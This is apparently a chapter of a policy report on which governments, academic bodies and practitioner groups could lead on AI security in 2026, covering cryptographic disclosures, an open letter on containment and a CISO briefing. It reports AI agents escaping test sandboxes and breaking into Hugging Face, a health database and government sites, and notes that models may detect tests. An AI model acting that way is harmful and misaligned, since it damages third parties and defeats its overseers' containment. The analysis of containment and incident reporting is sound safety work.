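| Stephanie Crowe | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Rajiv Gupta | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment |
| Catriona Robinson | National Cyber Security Centre, New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau |
| Richard Horne | National Cyber Security Centre, Britain | GCHQ |
| David Imbordino | Cybersecurity Directorate, United States | NSA |
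| Nick Andersen (acting) | CISA, United States | Department of Homeland Security |

All but Andersen work under parent organisations that collect signals intelligence, as the Australian copy of the statement shows for most of them (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). This gives the warning some weight, because such agencies see attacks that private firms don't. It also means readers had to take the evidence on trust, since the statement contains no incidents, test results or figures.

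The officials' main claim was that AI lowers the skill an attack takes and shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use. They asked leaders to do five things:

- disconnect systems that don't need to be online
- install patches faster
- replace software that its maker no longer supports
- limit who can reach critical systems
- rehearse for a breach, on the assumption that one will happen

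They also wanted defenders to use AI themselves, but at the time Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline on the US government's orders.

The officials acknowledged that none of these actions was new. Some practitioners were probably disappointed, but the advice is hard to dispute when so many companies still fail at the basics. The statement was probably written for CISOs who have spent years asking for money to replace old servers and could show it to their boards. An open letter from academics would have been much less useful for persuading them.

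However, the statement is a narrow response to AI risk. It is almost entirely about attackers who use AI. The officials mentioned that new vulnerabilities would emerge as AI systems evolve, but gave no specific advice on prompt injection, poisoned data or stolen models. They said nothing about AI systems that cause harm without an attacker, and asked nothing of frontier developers beyond a general appeal to industry. In the officials' defence, OpenAI had not yet disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but the agencies could have covered it in a second statement afterwards.

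NSA, the FBI and CISA returned to AI on September 8, when they accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. The agencies were at least treating AI models as something to protect, but they were also protecting American companies' commercial advantage, which security experts in other countries have less reason to defend.

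### Two ways of disclosing a weakness

In November and December 2026, AI companies disclosed two sets of discoveries about cryptography within a week. They gave one to outside experts in advance and the other to the US government.

On November 16, Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers its results on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The results included a new quantum computing attack on some lattice problems. On November 30, Anthropic published everything, and the cryptographers published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a newly formed panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

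CIRG explained why nobody needed to worry yet. A lattice of this type consists of several blocks of equal size. The new attack becomes relatively more efficient as the blocks grow, but NIST's standards fix the block size at 256 and add more blocks for greater security. Against even the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits. The group expected somebody to improve the attack, so it asked NIST to standardise more systems based on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to share which systems their models had failed to break.

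On December 2, the NSA urged the owners of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had privately disclosed the other discoveries, which affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but it didn't identify them. That day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the guidance. The next day, British officials confirmed that the discovery was real, according to The Register, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

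On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that they would move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027.

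### The case for secrecy

The maker of a flawed program can send out a patch within days. Fixing a mathematical weakness in an algorithm takes years, because everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it in browsers, bank cards, phones and factory equipment. In the meantime, anyone who knew which algorithm was weak could use their own AI models to attack it. The companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs".

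A government that is told first can also warn its allies and the people who run its own networks before the public hears, and it can get competing companies to act together. Eight rival companies are unlikely to have endorsed the same guidance on the same night without some official encouragement.

In cryptography, however, the people who can fix a problem are mainly those who write standards, protocols and software libraries, and coordinated disclosure would put them first. The NSA also breaks codes, and a weakness that only it and two companies know about helps it do that. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, asks in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) whether the NSA already knew. He argues that the US government's procedure for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or exploit it favours secrecy. He offers no evidence that the NSA knew, and nobody without access to classified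 information can settle the question.

The secret was also hard to keep. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, published his guess within hours in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). He noticed that the NSA had told readers to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two large ones. That included P-256, a smaller curve that secures much of the internet. The NSA also mentioned a rarer kind of cryptography that mostly uses curves about the size of P-256, but it accepted RSA as a stopgap. Since the news came from AI companies and the agency reported no progress on quantum computers, he inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers. He concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

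Valsorda's reasoning isn't conclusive. The NSA had left P-256 off its approved list years earlier, so its absence could partly reflect old policy. But a day later Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. He cautioned that cryptographers call something "broken" if any attack is faster than trying every key, even an impractical one. If Valsorda is right, the NSA couldn't tell defenders what to replace without also showing everyone else where to look, so withholding the name gained very little time.

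### Experts outside the room

Most independent experts could not check or explain the discovery. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Valsorda thought RSA might be fine for now. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories. Because these experts disagreed, a bank's security team could find a respected one to support almost any plan.

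*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the "increasingly dire speculation" that filled the gap, including fears that banks would become vulnerable within days or weeks. The price of Bitcoin plunged. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report that by Saturday a US official was assuring them that nobody needed to hoard food.

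NIST could have calmed people, because it writes the civilian standards and cryptographers know its staff. But it published only one short statement, late on December 3. It expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after looking at Anthropic's research, which Soghoian takes to mean the lattice results. It also promised to retire older algorithms faster, but did not say which ones had a problem. Soghoian found that the NSA, which much of the field regards as hostile, had given the most useful technical information. He understood that the experts who had learned the details were sworn to secrecy, and reports that they might get no further briefings if they spoke out.

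The restrictions may soon go further. Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA was considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work with AI, and first access to their findings. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relays that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused this work. Soghoian describes the same report more strongly, saying the NSA has shut the research down. The agency is also weighing ways to stop ordinary customers from using AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

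Such rules would make another post-quantum competition much harder. NIST's standards earned their reputation because anyone in the world could attack the candidates. Castryck and Decru worked in Belgium, and Europeans designed much of ML-KEM. Few such researchers could get an American security clearance, and many would not want one. The companies themselves objected to curbs on research a day before the Reuters report, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

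CIRG's review looks like a far better model, but it had an easier case. The lattice attack was too impractical to use, so publishing it endangered nobody. If the secret weaknesses threaten today's systems, full publication could have been reckless. As a middle course, Soghoian wants the government to brief outside cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST speaking publicly on its behalf. A panel like CIRG could have confirmed how urgent the problem was and which systems to replace first, without revealing the method. More people would then have known the secret, which would have raised the risk of a leak. Rumours of a "bombshell" in encryption were already circulating in the days before Anthropic published its lattice results, though nobody has shown that the reviewers started them.

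### What each agency could lead

Measured against the five criteria, the agencies' strengths hardly overlap. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Agency | Competence | Independence | Standing with security experts | Access | Speed and permanence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST | Strong in cryptography, growing in AI | Moderate | High | Limited | Slow but lasting |
| NIST's AI centre | Strong on testing models | Low in late 2026 | Falling since it stopped publishing | Good, mostly voluntary | Can act fast, unstable |
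| CISA | Strong on defence, short of staff | Moderate | High among operators | Late | Fast, weakened by cuts |
| NSA | Very strong | Low, because it also attacks | Respected and distrusted | Excellent | Fast and lasting |
| Britain's NCSC | Strong | Moderate, part of GCHQ | Good | Good | Fast and lasting |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Strong on how models behave | Moderate | Better known in AI than in security | Good, voluntary | Fairly fast, young |

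Governments are well placed to lead on AI-enabled attacks. They can warn thousands of organisations at once and set up new bodies in an emergency, as the Pentagon did when it created the first computer emergency response team twelve days after the Morris worm. Distrust of government matters less here, because a company can follow advice to patch faster whatever it thinks of the NSA.

If the American centre judged a frontier developer favourably, critics would want to know whether the verdict came from the evidence or from the White House. In late 2026 the centre offered them no published tests to examine. The British institute is a better candidate for now because it still publishes, but a reorganisation could change that. An international body, such as the one scientists have proposed, would at least not depend on a single government.

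Governments are least suited to lead when their own conduct is in question. In 1997, cryptographers didn't need the NSA's permission to say that nobody knew how to build key recovery securely. An expert who has accepted a secret briefing on the December weaknesses may know much more than those cryptographers did, but can't publish a warning if the government mishandles the response.

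## Universities, learned societies and think tanks

Professors can publish a warning without a secret briefing. On October 13, 2026, several hundred of them released *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), a short text about AI models that had broken out of tests and attacked other people's computers. The letter eventually had 420 signatories, and Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported signatories from 34 countries. The scientists wanted a new international body to set containment standards, which raises the question of whether an existing institution could set them instead.

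### What the models did outside their tests

OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face led other AI companies to make similar announcements. It prompted Anthropic to check its own tests for similar attacks, as Crellin (2026) reported in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, and Anthropic found three. Meta and Google then made their own announcements. By the end of September, the reported targets also included governments.

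| Developer | Target | When the public learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Late July |
| Meta | One company | Summer |
| Google | Three companies | September |
| OpenAI | A database of Australia's health system | September 24 |
| OpenAI | A UN website, and US government websites (attempts) | Late September |

The Google case comes from The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026), which also mentions an AI agent's failed attempt on Library and Archives Canada's website. Europa Press' *Más de 400 científicos de todo el mundo piden medidas más robustas* (2026) describes the UN and US government cases. Information Age's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that OpenAI's agents also took data from Modal Labs, which rents out computing power.

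The companies mostly chose when to speak and how much to reveal. In the Australian case, the prime minister told the public three months after the breach (Chee, 2026, *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight*). Accounts of the Hugging Face attack differ even on basic facts such as the number of agents. PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* refers to hundreds, while Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, describes a swarm of 1,000. Fortune reported that one of the models was an unreleased research system more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore have examined it beforehand.

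OpenAI admitted in a report published on August 26 that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the safeguards blocked them, so they used GLM 5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The security leaders who signed the June letter had complained about the same kind of obstacle.

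### Better alignment, stronger containment

The letter begins with two ways of looking at these incidents. One is as evidence that developers need better alignment, meaning models that reliably do what their developers intend. The other is as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which stronger sandboxes (isolated environments where software can run without affecting anything outside) would have prevented. The signatories argued that both improvements are necessary.

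They argue that a developer should allow a model to do only as much as people can predict it will do safely. At present people can't predict much, so the sandbox has to stay tight unless alignment research makes models more predictable.

Neither remedy is enough alone. A perfectly sealed model is safe but can't book a flight or fix a customer's server, so developers will always want to connect it to other systems. A model that behaves well in tests may have detected that it is being tested, so its good behaviour is a weak reason to give it unrestricted access.

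The scientists made three recommendations:

1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models able to carry out cyberattacks should immediately adopt containment they can be highly confident in, and should "initially default to airgapping".
2. Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise ways of aligning and containing models that need more access than an air gap allows, such as an internet connection. The body should also keep a record of containment failures.
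3. Organisations must report security incidents involving such failures to the body, which should eventually make them public.

The first recommendation fits the known cases well. Even OpenAI's models, which exploited an unknown flaw, needed a path to the internet, and a real air gap leaves none. Air gaps can still fail. Around 2009, the Stuxnet worm reached offline computers at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB stick. But somebody had to carry it in, which is much harder than finding one bug.

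The letter's wording is too loose, though. It doesn't define "cyber-capable", and if the June signatories were right, even older and free models are quite good at finding flaws. Read literally, the first recommendation also covers companies that deploy such models, but a chatbot behind an air gap can't serve anyone over the internet. The signatories presumably meant tests of the most capable new models. A regulator would need a threshold, such as Stamos's distinction between finding individual bugs and building complete attacks.

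The second recommendation is hardest to carry out for setups between an air gap and an open connection. For example, a test might let a model download software from an approved list but send nothing out, or reach the internet only while a person watches and can cut it off. Developers have to make such choices every week, and a common standard would let outsiders see which developers had been careless.

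Part of the registry already exists in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which is compiled from news articles. In August, it even logged an open letter from technology companies (OECD, *Tech Giants Warn of Surge in AI-Driven Cyberattacks, Urge Global Cyber Defense*, 2026). The monitor can't show what companies have kept to themselves, which is the main information a compulsory register would add.

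The scientists wanted publication for both "learning and accountability", which can conflict. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. In return they get some protection from penalties, so they report a great deal. An AI company that expects a fine or a lawsuit will tell the new body as little as it can. Aviation handles the conflict by keeping confidential reports separate from accident investigations, which are public. The letter doesn't go into such detail, and its word "eventually" sets no deadline for publication, whereas security researchers who report a vulnerability commonly give the maker 90 days before publishing.

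### Who wrote it and who signed

David Lie, who studies computer security at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026) that the drafters had first consulted people who work on AI and people who work on security. Nearly 70 of the signatories, about one in six, are Canadian, so the drafters probably began with people they knew. The letter appeared nearly three months after OpenAI's first disclosure, compared with two days for the June letter and the four months the cryptographers took in 1997.

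Reporters focused mostly on the AI researchers among the signatories. BetaKit's headline named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and Landymore's used the phrase "Godfathers of AI". APA's *Forscher fordern strengere Regulierung von KI-Modellen* (2026) called the signatories AI researchers, and dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) described all 400 as pioneers of AI. EFE's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) also named Stuart Russell, another well-known AI researcher.

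Roughly half of the list's 114 signatories with surnames beginning with A to F mainly study security, privacy or cryptography. They include the cryptographer Dan Boneh of Stanford, Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon, David Basin of ETH Zurich and Haixin Duan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Ron Deibert, whose Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto traces government spyware, also signed. Nearly all of the 114 work at universities or public research institutes, whereas many of the June signatories ran companies or corporate security departments.

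Fewer people from the encryption disputes signed the letter than one might expect. Hal Abelson, Matt Blaze and Whitfield Diffie, who wrote the joint reports from 1997 to 2021, did not sign. The letter is more like the European letters on message scanning, which hundreds of academics also signed, some at the same institutes. CISPA, for instance, defended its scientists' freedom to sign in 2025, and some of its staff signed the new letter.

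Many security academics signed a text that mentions "misaligned goals" as a possible cause of security failures. This was a change, because the profession had said less about this risk than about any other. A practitioner who saw only the headlines would have missed it and taken the text for another warning from Hinton and Bengio, who had signed many before. Without those two, though, the text might have made few headlines.

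### Objections to the letter

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to Reuters, he has argued that the incidents are mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. This objection is weaker than it appears, because the letter doesn't mention existential risk and its signatories accept that bad engineering is a reasonable description of what happened. Someone who fully agrees with LeCun could support all three recommendations, except for some of the work on alignment.

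The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the Commission, and SBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it on theirs. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the models escaped during tests. Lawyers could argue about whether the exemption covers a model that attacks a third party's server. The Act also doesn't guarantee the public a full account of what a company reports.

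The question of enforcement is harder to answer. An international body can write standards, but only governments can make companies follow them, and the leading developers are in two countries that distrust each other. Until October 11, according to Reuters, the Trump administration had been blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. A government that can shut out a close ally's testers can do the same to testers from an international body.

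Reuters and APA reported that the scientists considered voluntary commitments inadequate. The letter doesn't discuss such commitments, though its phrase "must be reported" clearly implies some compulsion. The criticism was evidently aimed at the accord that six companies had signed at the White House in September, which had no formal enforcement mechanism.

Air gaps also make research harder. Programmers constantly download code and documentation, so an isolated laboratory has to copy in everything a model might need and keep it up to date. A test of how an agent behaves on the open web isn't very realistic without the web, though large companies can afford to build imitations. Academics usually reach commercial models over the internet, so they can isolate the tools a model uses but not the model itself. The second recommendation partly addresses these problems, since it would allow more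 open arrangements once there is agreement on what is safe.

Other critics would find the letter too mild. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, argued in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that robust containment will probably take years to build while AI abilities advance much faster, so escapes will continue unless companies deliberately slow down. The letter's signatories did not ask for a slowdown. If they had, many of the security academics would probably not have signed, since they know about sandboxes but have no special knowledge of how fast AI should progress.

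The companies had begun to act before the letter appeared, so it didn't prompt their first steps. Europa Press reported that Anthropic had taken all its internal evaluations offline because it couldn't be sure of controlling its agents, and that OpenAI had temporarily paused training of its most capable models. On October 12, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also called for tighter rules and complained that household appliances get closer scrutiny than AI.

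Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already raised a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts in September. According to BetaKit, the board would regulate testing, evaluation and release, and include a way to report incidents. It would be more powerful than the body the scientists proposed, and therefore harder to agree on. Neither body existed by early December.

### The ACM, IEEE and USENIX

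Learned societies have members, money and a long memory, so they could keep working on the question after the signatories go back to teaching.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the largest society of computer scientists, with about 100,000 members. It took a public position on encryption in 1994, three years before the cryptographers' better-known report. After the Clipper announcement in 1993, its American policy committee assembled a panel that included Diffie, as well as an NSA official and Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who defended the chip. The panel's report, *Codes, Keys and Conflicts*, came out in June 1994 and explained the dispute without taking sides. The policy committee then separately urged the government to withdraw Clipper.

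This two-step method would suit AI agents. A panel that includes people who disagree can establish the facts, and a committee can then recommend what to do. But the ACM's members work on everything from databases to animation, and some work for frontier developers, so a committee that speaks for all of them tends towards principles that few people would dispute. The ACM's American committee issued principles for generative AI in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared, and they had little effect on what security teams do.

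The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is several times larger and also writes technical standards, including those behind Wi-Fi. In 2018, its board also took a clear political position, supporting strong encryption and opposing government back doors. Of the learned societies, it has the most relevant experience for the second recommendation. But its standards usually take years, and employees of the companies concerned do much of the drafting. This works for Wi-Fi because every manufacturer wants its devices to connect to everyone else's, whereas a containment standard would mostly burden the companies whose employees write it.

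USENIX is much smaller and best known for its security conference. It rarely comments on policy, but it has defended its authors. In 2001, the music industry threatened Edward Felten of Princeton and his colleagues over a paper on breaking digital watermarks, and they withdrew it from another conference. USENIX joined them in a lawsuit over their right to publish, and they presented the paper at the USENIX security conference that August. Researchers who test AI models today face similar legal threats under companies' terms of service. A society might do more for outside testing by helping to pay their lawyers than by publishing another open letter.

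None of the three has privileged access to frontier models. They also have less influence over practitioners than over academics, because a typical network defender has no reason to join them.

### How the National Academies produce a consensus study

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine have more formal authority. The government can ask them for advice, as it did on recombinant DNA and on whether cybersecurity should become a profession. Their main product is the consensus study, which goes through these steps:

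1. A sponsor, usually a federal agency, agrees on a written task and a budget with the Academies. Congress can order a study by law, and foundations sometimes pay for one.
2. The Academies choose a committee of unpaid experts, check them for conflicts of interest and publish the provisional list so that people can object.
3. The committee hears evidence in public, then argues and writes in private.
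4. Anonymous outside reviewers criticise the draft, and the committee has to answer them.
5. The Academies publish the report. The sponsor can't change the conclusions.

All this usually takes one to two years, and longer if the subject is sensitive. Congress ordered a study of encryption policy in November 1993, and *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* came out two and a half years later, in May 1996. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had accepted security clearances and heard the government's secret arguments. They concluded that the public could have a reasonable debate about encryption without the classified material, and that no law should ban the sale or use of encryption within the United States.

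Outside cryptographers may suspect that the secret information doesn't change the argument, but they can't prove it. A committee that has seen the information can say so with authority, as one was able to do in 1996 without revealing any of it. Such a committee would have been very useful after the confusion of December 2026, when experts under secrecy rules couldn't explain which algorithms had a problem.

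But a two-year study of how to contain the models of late 2026 would appear when those models were several generations old. The Academies should probably leave such questions to others and take on ones that will stay relevant for longer, such as who should hold confidential incident reports and when to publish them. They also have a faster format. In March 2020, they began answering government questions about COVID-19 in short letters, some of which took only days. The answers came through a standing committee of specialists on emerging diseases, which the Academies had just set up at the government's request.

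An Academies committee reaches its own conclusions, but its independence is limited because a sponsor has to fund the study. Most of that funding comes from the federal government, and in 2025 the Academies lost many contracts and laid off staff after the Trump administration cut spending on research. An administration that has stopped its own AI centre from publishing seems unlikely to commission an independent review of that decision, although Congress or a foundation could.

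### University centres

Universities often host the people who write joint reports. MIT published *Keys Under Doormats* in 2015, and Daniel Weitzner, who co-wrote it, ran the university's internet policy centre. The Hewlett Foundation provided much of the early money for such centres, giving MIT, Stanford and Berkeley $15 million each for cyber policy in 2014, and none of the three had to sell security products to survive.

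A centre can also lend its staff and reputation to people who have neither. The organisers of DEF CON, a large hacker conference, published a report with the University of Chicago's Cyber Policy Initiative in February 2025. Sven Cattell, who helps run the conference's AI programme, argues in Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) that occasional red teaming can't keep up with flaws in AI because they emerge unpredictably. He and the other organisers wanted different groups to work together continuously, as they do on ordinary software.

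The weaknesses are small size and limited access to the best models. A typical centre has a few senior people who also teach, and it may shrink when a grant ends. Testing the best models is expensive, and the companies that sell access also fund academic research, donate computing time and hire graduates. A tenured professor can still criticise these companies, but doctoral students may be more careful because many will apply to them for jobs.

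### RAND and the theft of model weights

RAND, a large American research organisation, published what is probably the most influential think-tank work on AI security, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report, by a team led by Sella Nevo, examines how someone might steal a frontier model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Weights are very expensive to produce but fit on a few hard drives, and a thief who copies them can run the model without paying for the training.

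The team described 38 methods of attack and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers a company could expect to keep out. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand those states' highest-priority operations. The team thought level 5 would take years and need help from governments.

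The advice was mostly familiar to security engineers, such as keeping the weights in a few closely monitored places, letting fewer people near them, planning for insider threats, and hiring outsiders to attempt a break-in. RAND's scale of security levels was new. It let critics ask which level a company had reached, when previously nobody could dispute a company's claim that it took security seriously. Google DeepMind referred to the levels in its 2025 safety framework when it set out how well it should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. Companies still largely grade themselves, so the levels are more useful as a shared vocabulary than as proof of how secure a company is.

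Nevo and Dan Lahav, one of his co-authors, have kept making the case in public. In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, they stressed that stealing a model's weights threatens safety as well as trade secrets, because whoever has the weights can get around the developer's safeguards. Staff from Lahav's company, Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), worked with RAND staff on the 2026 research agenda on AI security. Irregular also ran the Anthropic and Meta tests that went wrong. Even leading experts had left an avoidable gap, which supports the scientists' case for outside standards.

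RAND's levels measure how hard it is to break in, whereas the October letter is about models escaping. Some defences help with both problems. For example, a strict limit on how much data can leave a data centre would slow down a thief or a model trying to copy itself elsewhere. But nobody has an equally well-known scale for containment, and the new body could reasonably start by writing one.

### Other think tanks and their donors

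Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 with $55 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It mostly analyses policy. In a 2025 paper, for example, Andrew Lohn examined whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, and found that the answer depends on many separate changes, some of which may favour attackers and others defenders. The work is sober and officials read it, but the centre doesn't usually try to organise the profession.

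In December 2020, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) launched the Ransomware Task Force, which brought together more than 60 experts from security companies, governments, the police and charities. They published 48 recommendations the following April. They took four months, as long as the cryptographers took in 1997, with about five times as many people. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Rapid7 all supplied leaders for the task force, so it had little reason to be hard on software makers. IST's donors have included Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist.

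Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945. Its Global Risk Program covers threats that could destroy or permanently damage humanity. In January 2026 the Federation published a report on AI, cyber operations and global risk, based on a workshop (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). It had earlier announced $1.5 million from the Future of Life Institute for work on AI and global risks. Security professionals know the Federation less well than the other two organisations, but they could learn from its founders, who built a dangerous technology and then campaigned about it for decades.

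A few donors fund much of this work. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for research on AI and other emerging risks. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, another donor, campaigns against superintelligence. Practitioners who already think AI risk is hype will notice these ties and may suspect that the donors influenced the conclusions.

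A 2025 RAND study is some evidence against that suspicion, because its findings were less alarming than a donor who wanted alarm would have liked. The researchers examined whether AI could make humanity extinct and concluded that this would be immensely difficult, though they couldn't rule it out. Still, donors can shape a field without dictating findings, because they decide which questions get staff. A think tank that spends three years on the theft of AI model weights may have nobody free to study hospitals with old servers.

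### Credibility without access

The ratings below use the same five criteria as for government agencies, and are just as rough.

| Body | Competence | Independence | Standing with the profession | Access | Speed and permanence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACM and IEEE | Strong, but spread over all of computing | Good, though some members work for developers | High among academics, modest among practitioners | Little | Slow but lasting |
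| USENIX | Strong in security research | Good | High among researchers | Little | Lasting, with a small policy role |
| National Academies | Can recruit almost anyone | High, but sponsors choose the questions | Respected, rather distant | Secret evidence, if the government agrees | Usually one to two years, days for short advice |
| University centres | Strong, with few people | Mostly high | Good among researchers | Limited | Fairly fast, dependent on grants |
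| RAND | Strong in security and AI | Moderate | Growing | Fairly good | Months, lasting |
| CSET, IST and others | Varies | Moderate, with few donors | Best at IST | Limited | Months, dependent on donors |

An expert can give independent advice without a large institution. On July 26, 2026, Eric Rescorla, who edited the current version of the protocol that secures web traffic, posted a working draft titled *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026). It covers all three kinds of AI risk, which few of the committees and agencies have done in one document. But one person can't publish a register of incidents or answer a minister's questions for the next ten years.

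The most practical arrangement might be to divide the work among several of these bodies. A think tank that has run a task force could supply the staff, the academics who signed in October could write the technical report, and the National Academies could study the questions about law and secrecy, which would take longer. They could have something useful ready in about four months, well before governments agree on an international body.

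Access would still be a problem, but academics have got around uncooperative companies before. In 2016, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received suspicious text messages and forwarded them to Citizen Lab. From those messages, its researchers and the security firm Lookout uncovered an expensive piece of spyware without needing its maker's agreement. Within about ten days, Apple had fixed the flaws the spyware used. Organisations that AI agents have broken into hold similar evidence in their own records, and could share it with a university now without asking the agents' developer.

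## Practitioner associations, conferences and company coalitions

University researchers took nearly three months to publish a short letter about AI models that had escaped from tests. Over a weekend in April 2026, practitioners working mostly at night wrote a 30-page briefing on AI-enabled attacks.

### A briefing in three nights

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, CISOs who had no access to it wanted to know what to do. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a training company, recalls in *The Mythos CISO Briefing* that everybody was preparing their own response and "nobody was coordinating". On Friday, April 10, Gadi Evron, who runs the AI security company Knostic, asked Lee to help him write a document and release it on Monday. Rich Mogull, chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), joined them, and they finished *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”* (Evron,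 Mogull and Lee, 2026) in three nights.

Four organisations put their names to it, but only two are associations in the usual sense. The CSA is a non-profit with corporate members and local chapters, and volunteers run OWASP's generative AI project. SANS is a business that offers more than 85 courses and calls itself by far the largest provider of security training. The fourth, [un]prompted, is a conference that Evron chairs, according to his speaker's profile for the ISSA LA Security Summit (2026). [un]prompted's *Call for Speakers* (2026) asks for evidence from real work and bans product pitches and marketing.

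The SANS Institute (2026) counted more than 60 named contributors and over 250 CISOs who reviewed the text by editing a live draft. Contributors included Schneier, Moussouris, the former NSA official Rob Joyce, and Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA. Reviewers worked for companies such as Netflix and Wells Fargo, but everybody took part as an individual. This probably let many of them take part without clearing it with their employer's legal department. The subject also helped, since few employers object to a CISO warning about criminals.

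Olson's theory fits this case fairly well. Evron sells AI security, so he had more to gain than most from CISOs taking AI seriously, and he did much of the organising. The contributors only had to agree and comment on a draft, and in return they were listed alongside famous colleagues.

### Thirteen risks and eleven actions

The core of the briefing is a risk register, a 13-row table of what could go wrong and how serious it would be. A public wiki's summary of the May 1 version, also titled *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”*, lists five of the rows as critical, seven as high and one as medium.

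The first row is about attackers exploiting flaws faster, partly by studying patches. An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch to see what changed and work out where the flaw was. This used to take a skilled person days or longer. If AI does it in hours, attackers can quickly use each new patch to target anyone who hasn't installed it. The last row is "AI Hype and Confusion", which Lee added because security teams were wasting their attention on commentary, though he recognised that his own document added to it.

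Lee argued hardest for describing each risk as a faster version of an old one, and removed the word "unprecedented" wherever he could. This made the briefing more useful, because it is easier for a CISO to adjust a patching schedule than to prepare for something entirely new.

The 11 actions each have a start date and a deadline. The first is to point AI agents at the company's own code that week, before writing any policy about it, and Lee reports a good deal of argument over the order. The sixth, updating risk models, was added late, after the group noticed that the register listed outdated models as a problem but none of the actions addressed it. The eleventh, which the briefing calls "VulnOps", is to set up, within a year, a permanent team that uses AI to find and repair vulnerabilities in all the company's software.

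Some of the advice conflicts. Companies should install patches faster but also wait before accepting new code, in case somebody has tampered with it. Evron and colleagues acknowledged the conflict and left companies to find a balance.

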